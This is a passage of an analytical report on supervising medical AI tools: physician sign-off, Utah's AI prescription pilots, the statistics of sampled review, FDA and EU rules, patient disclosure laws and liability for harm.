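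Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* quotes the researchers as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, similarly objected that the study cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without the study's close oversight. Google has since started a nationwide US trial that compares AI-supported visits with ordinary ones. That trial can address whether patients benefit, which the earlier study could not because it had no comparison group.

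### Advice that waits for a physician

Live supervision takes as much of a physician's time as the conversation itself, so it can't relieve a shortage of physicians and makes sense mainly for early testing. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam call live supervision one way among others to protect patients, and point to Google's simulated studies of oversight after the chat.

Those studies used *guardrailed AMIE*, a version that takes the patient's history but gives no individual medical advice. If the woman on the stairs asked it whether she had a clot, it would have to refer the question to a physician. The model ends the conversation once it has enough information, then prepares a differential diagnosis and a management plan that only the overseeing physician can see. The patient receives advice after the physician approves it.

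In simulated consultations with actors as patients, guardrailed AMIE gave the overseeing physician better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did. This is encouraging about the quality of the material a physician would have to approve. But an actor's condition can't get worse while the advice waits for approval, so these consultations couldn't measure the harm from delay, which is the main danger that sign-off adds.

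Withholding advice would have spared the Boston patient the mention of lymphoma, at least until someone was there to explain it. But a strict rule against advice would be dangerous for a patient with crushing chest pain. A clinic that uses this design needs an exception that lets the chatbot give emergency advice without a physician's approval. This would be the only advice that no physician checks before the patient sees it, and mistakes do the most damage in emergencies, so it should be a fixed message that errs towards sending people to hospital.

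Sign-off also works only if the physician is willing to reject the model's advice. The overseeing physician has not met the patient and sees a summary with a diagnosis already attached, which encourages automation bias. Even the trained doctors tested by Qazi and colleagues did worse when the advice contained planted errors. A clinic could reduce the problem by hiding the model's diagnosis until the physician has written one down, but that would take longer than three minutes, and clinics under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

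### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing whether supervision can safely loosen over time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain rules for a company. A company that breaks the terms of its agreement may lose its place in the program immediately, under the state law reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*.

In a Utah pilot, Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) set the term of Doctronic's agreement at 12 months. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system can't renew controlled drugs, start a patient on a new drug or change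 a treatment plan.

A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can issue renewals in that class on its own. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, as the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible, because 250 easy renewals of a blood pressure drug are little evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a true serious error rate of up to 1.2%.

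The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, gives the state's early results. At that point, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, the risk ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

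Because a clinician authorised every request, the lack of serious incidents mostly shows that the AI and clinician together were safe. The disagreements are more informative about the AI, because they show what it would have done alone. But Doctronic classified them itself, and the report does not give the number of disagreements or renewals. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only comments about such things as round-the-clock access and service in several languages.

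Before launch, Doctronic said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, since the physician may be wrong, or the physician and the system may both be wrong. The differences in the remaining 1% could also be harmless or dangerous.

Utah's medical licensing board protested that the state had not consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) denied having any financial interest and described each agreement as a controlled test of safety. That description is fair while a physician reviews every request, because each case then produces both an AI decision and a human one. Once physicians review only a tenth of the cases, the risk to patients rises and the test produces much less data.

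The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks similar disputes could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have the same kind of programme. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI, which the section on liability describes.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further because the AI issues new prescriptions. Its app scans the patient's face, asks about their medical history and scores the acne's severity. It can choose from only eight creams and gels. The pilot accepts adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, among others, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

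Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them until about the 500th patient, and check a sample from then on. Reports differ on how often these checks happen. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes weekly reviews followed by a monthly check of at least 10%, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples. For a given number of patients, weekly checks find errors sooner than monthly checks, but do not find more of them. A patient who uses the wrong cream every evening might apply it seven times before a weekly review and 30 times before a monthly one.

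Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the rate is the same in the pilot, physicians would disagree with up to 16 of the 400 prescriptions that patients receive before anyone has reviewed them. Most of those disagreements would probably be about the strength or choice of acne cream. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. This is the best argument for starting with acne, but it gives little support for moving on to other drugs. The company has said it is exploring birth control, which can cause blood clots.

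John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to any AI practising medicine alone. An AI that did so would have to meet the same high standards as a human, and Whyte doubts that it can. Nolla tried to address the objection raised against Doctronic. It consulted the licensing board before launch, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

Closer review would not catch every error, because the reviewers see the same photographs and answers as the AI. If a patient does not know that she is pregnant, neither the AI nor the physician will find out from the questionnaire. The pilot has other ways to detect such problems. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve move to a human clinician (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

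### How likely a sample is to catch a rare error

Suppose that a fraction *r* of prescriptions contains a particular serious error, and that physicians review *n* of them and always recognise the error. The chance that they see it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 100 and 500 patients in Nolla's first two stages, and then to a 10% sample.

| How common the error is | Chance of seeing it in the first 100 | Chance of seeing it in the first 500 | Prescriptions issued before a 10% sample has a 95% chance of including it |
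|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 300,000 |

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably get through both of the closely supervised stages unseen. Physicians then have to find it in the 10% sample they review, and the last column shows how long that can take. In every row, about 30 patients have received the error by then. Each affected patient has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 30 are left out is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. On average, the first case physicians see is the tenth to occur.

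Cheaper treatment may justify ten or even 30 patients getting sore skin, but it would not justify the same number getting a dangerous dose of a blood thinner. The size of the sample should therefore depend on the worst harm the drug can do, and for some drugs the sample needs to be 100%.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only half of those they see, nearly 60 patients will have received the error before there is a 95% chance that someone has noticed it. A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding a few known ones to the sample. Without such a test, a month with no errors found could mean that the AI did well or that the reviewers were approving answers without reading them carefully.

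A better sample would contain more of the risky cases. Suppose 1,000 prescriptions include ten errors, six of them among the 50 prescriptions for patients who take several other medicines. A random 10% sample would contain one error on average. If physicians instead reviewed those 50 prescriptions and 50 random ones from the rest, they would see about six. They would still need the random ones, because these can reveal errors where nobody expected them.

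A model's confidence may not identify the risky cases. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, and it did not predict accuracy. Nolla's app refers patients to a physician when its confidence is too low. Unlike AMIE, it assesses photographs, so its confidence may be more reliable. The company can check this during the first 500 patients by comparing the confidence scores for prescriptions that physicians accepted and rejected. If the scores are similar, the referrals offer little protection against the AI's most dangerous mistakes, the ones it makes confidently.

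### When to supervise more closely again

Most of the published detail on these pilots is about when to loosen supervision. It is just as important to decide beforehand when to tighten it, because a company whose prices depend on light supervision will find reasons to wait for more data before adding more.

After a serious injury, or an error that could have caused one, all similar cases should go back under sign-off the same day. If physicians review a 10% sample, for an error they find by chance there are probably about nine similar ones they have not seen. They should therefore also check earlier prescriptions for the same drug or type of patient, and contact anyone affected.

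A rising rate of disagreement is harder to interpret. If physicians normally disagree with 4% of prescriptions, a monthly sample of 100 will contain nine or more disagreements by chance only about 2% of the time, so nine would be a reasonable threshold for returning to full review. But if the true rate doubled to 8%, the sample would reach that threshold only about 41% of the time, so the first month's review would miss the increase more often than not. Small programmes should combine several months of results or review more than 10% of prescriptions.

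A change of model should restart the count of supervised conversations. The Boston researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a practical reason and expected little loss of quality, and a physician still watched every conversation. In a pilot that had already moved to reviewing only a sample of conversations, the same switch would give patients a model that nobody had closely supervised. New drugs, languages and patient groups should also restart the count, at least for the cases they affect.

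Physician supervision has probably become a formality if approvals take a few seconds each, if physicians miss most of the planted errors, or if a backlog delays weekly reviews by a month. The remedy is to take on new patients more slowly until the physicians catch up.

The system should bring a clinician into a conversation at once if the patient shows warning signs of an emergency, is pregnant, has thoughts of suicide or asks to speak to a person, whatever stage the programme has reached. It has to keep checking for these after the first screening because a patient's real concern may come out only during the chat, as it did with the two Boston patients.

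Someone other than the company should decide when supervision can loosen again. Two other firms in Utah's programme, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. In October the state also announced a partnership with outside evaluators (Utah Department of Commerce, *Commerce News & Announcements*). After a serious error, approval should require a new run of fully reviewed cases, long enough to detect the error if it still occurs at the same rate. For an error that affected one patient in 1,000, that means about 3,000 cases, 30 times as many as Nolla's physicians must approve before its AI first prescribes alone.

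## Conditions for use set by regulators and professional bodies

Doctronic and Nolla Health had to reach an agreement with Utah before their software could prescribe. Most tools that US clinicians consult never go through a similar process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its makers intend it for diagnosing or treating disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software. A company can sell an exempt tool without first showing the FDA that it works.

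### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It is non-binding guidance, which the agency revised on January 6 and corrected on January 29. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results, guidelines and published studies.
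3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two conditions limit the data an exempt tool can use. For the woman on the stairs, it could use the radiologist's written report of her CT scan but not the scan itself. It could use a single oxygen reading, but the FDA treats hourly readings as a pattern, so software that analyses them for signs of deterioration is a device. This restricts the use of reasoning models, many of which accept images as well as text.

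Under the second criterion, the FDA expects general medical information to come from sources that someone has independently checked for accuracy, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A language model trained on a large part of the internet cannot easily meet that standard. A developer can have the model search the medical literature and cite what it finds, but the model's answer may still depend on what it learned in training.

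The third criterion excludes tools for patients. The FDA counts these as devices but chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of them. The criterion also excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction instead of options. Under the January guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most existing policy remains.

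### What the clinician has to be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians who the tool is for, which inputs it needs, how it was built and tested, and what is known or missing for the patient. The last would help the woman's doctor most, because a line reading "no information on recent surgery" could prompt the doctor to go back and ask about her knee.

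In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because clinicians cannot see which parts of the record it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

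A reasoning model could meet the first two demands with good documentation and a list of inputs. The third is much harder to meet because a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer. But the FDA accepts other ways of enabling review, so a developer might argue that citations and a clear medical argument are enough. Even if the citations and argument don't show how the model reached a recommendation, a doctor can use them to judge whether it is reasonable, which is arguably what matters for the patient.

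The criterion also concerns whether the software allows clinicians to review its recommendations, and clinicians may not do so. In the Lahore trial, planted errors misled even trained doctors. The FDA suggests that some developers test whether users can review the recommendations. A test that included a few wrong recommendations would be more informative than asking users whether the explanation was clear.

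### Why urgent use tends to fail

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

The period a prediction covers can change whether the FDA's device rules apply to otherwise identical software. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid those rules. If it uses the same information to predict the risk over the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

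A doctor in a routine clinic might enter a patient's symptoms, vital signs and blood results into a reasoning model, which returns a ranked list of diagnoses. A doctor in an emergency department might enter into the same model the radiologist's report on a patient whose speech has suddenly become slurred, and ask whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. That drug can prevent disability if doctors give it within a few hours, but it can also cause fatal bleeding.

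| Criterion | Diagnoses in a routine clinic | Treatment of a suspected stroke |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Met with a written report; not met if the model reads the scan |
| Medical information | Met if the sources are well accepted | The same |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met by a list of options | Not met if the model recommends a specific treatment |
| Independent review | Met if the doctor can see the inputs, evidence and gaps | Not met, because there is too little time |

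The guidance includes examples close to both cases. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a professional a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. But it treats a tool as a device if it uses a radiologist's score to advise on drug treatment for a suspected stroke, or if it advises whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Rewriting the stroke advice as a list of options might satisfy the third criterion, but it would not give the doctor more time to check the advice.

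The case of the woman on the stairs lies between these two. Her doctor may use an exempt tool at a routine appointment, but the clot that the tool should suggest is an emergency. The criteria depend on the use the developer intends, and nobody knows how urgent her case is until someone thinks of the clot. A general model will also answer an emergency doctor's question about stroke, whatever use its developer intended. The best evidence on reasoning models with real patients also comes from an emergency department, where a developer would find the exemption hardest to claim.

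A developer can still apply for permission to market a product that counts as a device, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical technology. Very few of them, if any, work like a reasoning model. Reasoning models are a type of generative AI, the class of models that produce text, images or other content, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to one exception, an UpDoc product cleared by the agency in December 2025, which has a conversational front end but follows a fixed protocol.

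### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the agency has not addressed whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, wants formal guidance to follow. That could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and that the main guidance came several years later.

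The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The proposal has four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

| | Milder consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
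| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for stroke |

These examples, which Innolitics takes from the paper, show why both axes are needed. Wrong advice about chest pain can kill someone even though the software takes no action. On this grid, Nolla's acne prescriptions would rate high on independence and fairly low on consequences.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's two axes to the probability and severity of harm, the usual components of risk. The comparison is only partly right, because although greater independence removes a chance to catch errors, the probability of harm also depends on how often the software makes them. An accurate system that acts alone could harm fewer people than a poor one whose advice a tired doctor approves. The grid is therefore better for deciding how much evidence to require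 than for predicting how many patients will be harmed.

The FDA has not specified how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. Covington also points out that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, a question that matters most to companies that offer a general chatbot.

### Assessing a model as one would a clinician

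Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, which is impractical when users can type anything. The FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how clinicians qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The developer would first test the product on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, and keep checking it after release. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate the final product as users would encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is the general model, such as GPT-6 Astra, on which a company builds its product.

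The proposed benchmarks cover ten abilities, and several address weaknesses researchers have already found. They include how quickly the product recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and whether it reassures people too readily, asks follow-up questions, or changes its answer when someone rewords the case. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure.

For the second stage, the FDA lists five kinds of study. Earlier research on medical models includes something close to each.

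| Approach | What happens | A similar study |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The model works on past patients' records | o1 and 76 emergency patients in Boston |
| Shadow deployment | The model runs during real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | AMIE's management plans, which researchers stored unseen |
| Standardised patients | The model talks to trained actors | Guardrailed AMIE |
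| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | The panel that reviewed 1,000 AI Consult alerts |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | AI Consult and 9,691 patients in Nairobi |

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, so it could miss a result like the one for AI Consult. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans made with that tool, but the trial found no clear benefit to patients.

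The choice of comparison matters just as much. The FDA suggests comparing a product with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or a median clinician in practice. These two standards could be very different. At the Nairobi clinics, a product could match the typical clinician and still get about half of treatments wrong. Comparison with a median clinician makes more sense where patients would otherwise see that clinician than where a specialist is available.

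The analogy with doctors also has limits. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam can be trusted to notice that a patient has no brain, but models that do well on exams have failed on that kind of question. Benchmarks for models therefore need to include cases that would be too easy to put in an exam for doctors. A supplier's update can also change a model overnight, which has no equivalent in doctors. A blind spot in a popular model affects everyone who uses it, not only one doctor's patients.

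Lenz objects that the two stages are mostly familiar forms of device testing under new names. Developers have to decide what a product must do before they can set a pass mark, and Lenz also notes that the FDA does not explain how to do this for software whose answers vary.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this because a study before launch tests only one version of a model. That is fair, but monitoring finds an error only after it has reached patients, so the trade is easier to defend for an acne cream than for stroke treatment. Lenz adds that the agency has offered similar trades for other devices but been reluctant to make them.

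### Functions for patients

The FDA asks whether software for patients should count as riskier than the same software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links this question to the fourth criterion, which also depends on whether the user can evaluate the output. The FDA raises the same concern about generalists who use a tool built for specialists.

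Conversations can also drift from general information to advice about what to do. The woman on the stairs might begin by asking what causes breathlessness, and ten messages later the model might tell her to rest and see how she feels in the morning. The FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole, and would not treat advice as less directive because the model added "talk to your doctor". It would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so a product could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

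The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to any presumption that patient-facing functions are riskier. The business federation argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the medical decision. A tool that prepares questions for an appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The argument is reasonable, but it also supports the FDA's concern about patients who use a model alone, because there is no step between the output and their decision.

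### What industry, hospitals and physicians asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, an article on the competing advice the agency was getting. Commenters disagree most sharply about who should do the work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective rules for placing a product on them, because it fears that small differences in wording could otherwise lead to very different requirements. It rejects the term "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests. Testing specific tasks makes sense, since models can name the right diagnosis and still skip the next step. But narrow tests would miss what happens when a patient changes the subject, so the FDA probably needs both narrow and broad tests.

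Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. In an earlier letter to the FDA about AI devices, the American Hospital Association warned that existing rules do not fully account for bias, hallucinations and performance that changes over time, but also asked for flexibility.

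According to Healthcare Dive, the same division appeared in more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

The developer and the hospital both need to check the tool. The developer knows when it has changed the model and can run thousands of test cases, but only the hospital can see that its doctors paste in notes without the medication list, or that the tool handles its nurses' abbreviations badly. It would be sensible for the developer to test every version and announce changes, and for the hospital to check how the tool works with its own patients and staff.

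Congress may change which health AI products the FDA oversees before the FDA does so itself. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, would specify which products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

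### The American Medical Association's policies

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted two sets of policies on AI. In the first, on clinical decision support, the association wants AI to assist physicians and remain under their oversight. It will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for citing evidence, validating tools and explaining their output. In the second, it opposes insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when they decide whether to pay for care. It calls for annual reviews of insurers' tools, and for audits whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change significantly.

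The association will argue for these positions, but they do not bind hospitals or developers. The audit policy is the most concrete, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to insurers, since a model update can affect a diagnosis as easily as a payment decision. The call for explainable tools is harder to meet, for the same reason as the FDA's fourth criterion.

### What a hospital should do before deployment

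A hospital may receive an exempt tool that no regulator has examined, so the hospital's own checks may be the only ones. In the United States, most of these checks come from professional guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary recommendations in September 2025 on governance, local testing, monitoring and staff training.

A hospital should start by listing the permitted uses in enough detail that a doctor can tell whether a case falls within them. "Clinical support" is too vague. A better description is "suggesting diagnoses for adult outpatients from typed notes, but not for suspected stroke, sepsis or chest pain, and not from images", which also keeps the tool close to the uses that the FDA exempts.

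The hospital should then test the tool on its own patients, first on old records and then in shadow mode. If the model misses the diagnosis in 20 of 200 old cases, its miss rate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 15%. That estimate is precise enough to reject a bad tool, but if only ten of the patients were pregnant, the test provides almost no evidence about its accuracy for pregnant patients. The hospital can add more such cases or leave pregnant patients out of the permitted uses.

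Staff need training on the particular tool, including its known failures and the information it does not receive. The hospital should also log the model version, the input, the output and the clinician's decision. Without the version and the input, nobody can work out whether an error came from the model, an update or information missing from the notes.

After an update, the hospital should rerun the same 200 cases. Suppose the new version gets six of the old misses right but misses 16 cases that the old one got right. The total rises from 20 misses to 30:

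20 − 6 + 16 = 30

With two separate samples of 200 patients, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. Because the cases are the same, the hospital can compare the 16 new failures with the six corrections. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. Doctors can also read the 16 cases in an afternoon and find out what they have in common.

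This works only if the hospital knows that the model has been updated. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may not know either. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their models and commit to announcing updates. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night, which would catch unannounced changes. A hospital could do the same with a few dozen cases, although small changes would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the model's answers.

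Many hospitals have told ECRI that they lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools are performing as intended. In December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data from US hospitals and publish the results in a monitoring tool. But the contract covers AI-enabled devices, so it may do little for the exempt tools that doctors use for second opinions.

### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

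The European Union has no exemption like the American one. Under its device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body. The EU's AI Act classes AI in such products as high-risk, and separately lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. The Act would therefore require human oversight of both the routine clinic tool and the stroke tool.

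Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These rules make several of the voluntary American steps compulsory, but they cannot ensure that a doctor who is aware of automation bias resists it.

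The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, which could change the duties again. OpenEvidence cited the AI Act when it left the EU this year, before the high-risk duties for medical devices had begun to apply.

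The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies medical device law to software according to the maker's intended use. The rules in Great Britain are older than the EU's and put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, which needs no outside assessment, though the MHRA plans to move some of it to a higher class. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. When NHS organisations introduce health software, with or without AI, a safety standard already requires them to have a clinician take responsibility for safety and to keep a record of hazards.

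### Telling patients that AI is involved

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. For example, if a patient asks her clinic about ibuprofen and a chatbot answers directly, the clinic must include a notice, but it doesn't have to if a nurse reviews the answer first.

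This gives clinics a reason to have someone review the messages, but a quick glance removes the need for a notice just as a careful check does. Patients whose messages were only glanced at therefore get no notice, though they would benefit from it most.

Since January 2026, Texas has had a broader rule that requires providers to tell patients about any use of AI in their care, no later than the day of treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Unlike California's law on messages, it would cover a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion. However, a general notice on an intake form might satisfy the rule, and the woman would not learn from it whether a model had influenced her diagnosis. Neither law helps when she uses ChatGPT at home, because no provider is involved and she already knows that she is talking to AI.

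## Who answers for harm when a model errs

A notice that AI was involved is of little use to a patient who has already been harmed. The woman's doctor might type her symptoms into a model, which suggests a panic attack, and send her home. If the clot nearly kills her two days later and leaves her with a damaged heart, she could sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software, but she would have to prove something different against each. Courts have decided hardly any cases like hers, so lawyers mostly argue from rules that judges developed for doctors, drugs and machines.

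### What the patient would have to prove

A claim against the doctor would be for *malpractice*, which is negligence by a professional. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) lists the elements that US and German law share: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. This doctor plainly owed her a duty. To prove a breach, she would have to convince the court that a competent doctor would have looked for a clot in someone who became breathless three weeks after a knee operation. Most would have, whatever a model suggested. Causation may be harder to prove, because she has to show that treatment two days earlier would probably have prevented the injury to her heart.

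In the United States, a lay jury usually chooses between the experts each side has hired. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the doctor met the standard of care.

A claim against the company could rest on *product liability*. In principle, the patient has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, not that the maker was careless. But one wrong answer does not prove a defect, because every diagnostic tool is sometimes wrong. She would probably need to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that asks breathless patients about recent surgery, or that the company knew of a weakness and failed to warn about it. In the United States, makers of medical products can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient.

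A patient harmed by a model's error may be unable to bring a product liability claim, because the law in some countries does not treat software as a product. Phillips explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (2026) that product liability law in England and Wales appears not to cover standalone AI, though it would cover AI built into a physical object such as a smart fridge. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform there, plans to review the subject.

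The hospital can be liable in two ways. The first is for the negligence of its employees, so if a patient wins a suit against an employed doctor, the hospital usually pays. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, a patient generally has to show that it presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this. The second is for the hospital's own negligence, such as choosing a tool carelessly or failing to supervise its use. Courts developed that rule for hospitals that let incompetent doctors practise, and patients' lawyers would have to persuade them to extend it to software. A good first case would be one against a hospital that saw its tool's misses rise from 20 to 30 in 200 test cases after an update and did nothing.

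| Claim | Against | What the woman must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor | Care below the standard, which caused her injury | Showing that earlier treatment would have helped |
| Product liability | The software company | A defect that caused her injury | Showing that a wrong answer came from a defect, and that software is a product |
| Vicarious liability | The hospital | Negligence by someone the hospital answers for | Contractors |
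| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital | Careless selection, testing or supervision of the tool | Little precedent for software |

Causation is harder to prove when nobody can explain how the software reached its answer. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, says that a poor model that is opaque may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers can't show that the opaque model caused the harm. With a reasoning model, a lawyer can show the jury a chain of thought, but it may omit what actually produced the answer.

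### Eight ways a recommendation can turn out

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price and colleagues classified the doctor's legal position by whether the model recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Suppose the woman's doctor has found the clot and is choosing a dose of blood thinner. The full dose is standard care, but it makes her bleed if she needs a reduced one. A reduced dose, which is not standard care, lets the clot grow if she needs the full one.

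| Model recommends | Is it right for her? | Doctor | Result | Doctor's exposure under traditional law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | Yes | Follows | She recovers | None |
| Full dose | Yes | Overrides | The clot grows | High |
| Full dose | No | Follows | She bleeds | Low |
| Full dose | No | Overrides | She recovers | None |
| Reduced dose | Yes | Follows | She recovers | None |
| Reduced dose | Yes | Overrides | She bleeds | Low, but could rise |
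| Reduced dose | No | Follows | The clot grows | High, but could fall |
| Reduced dose | No | Overrides | She recovers | None |

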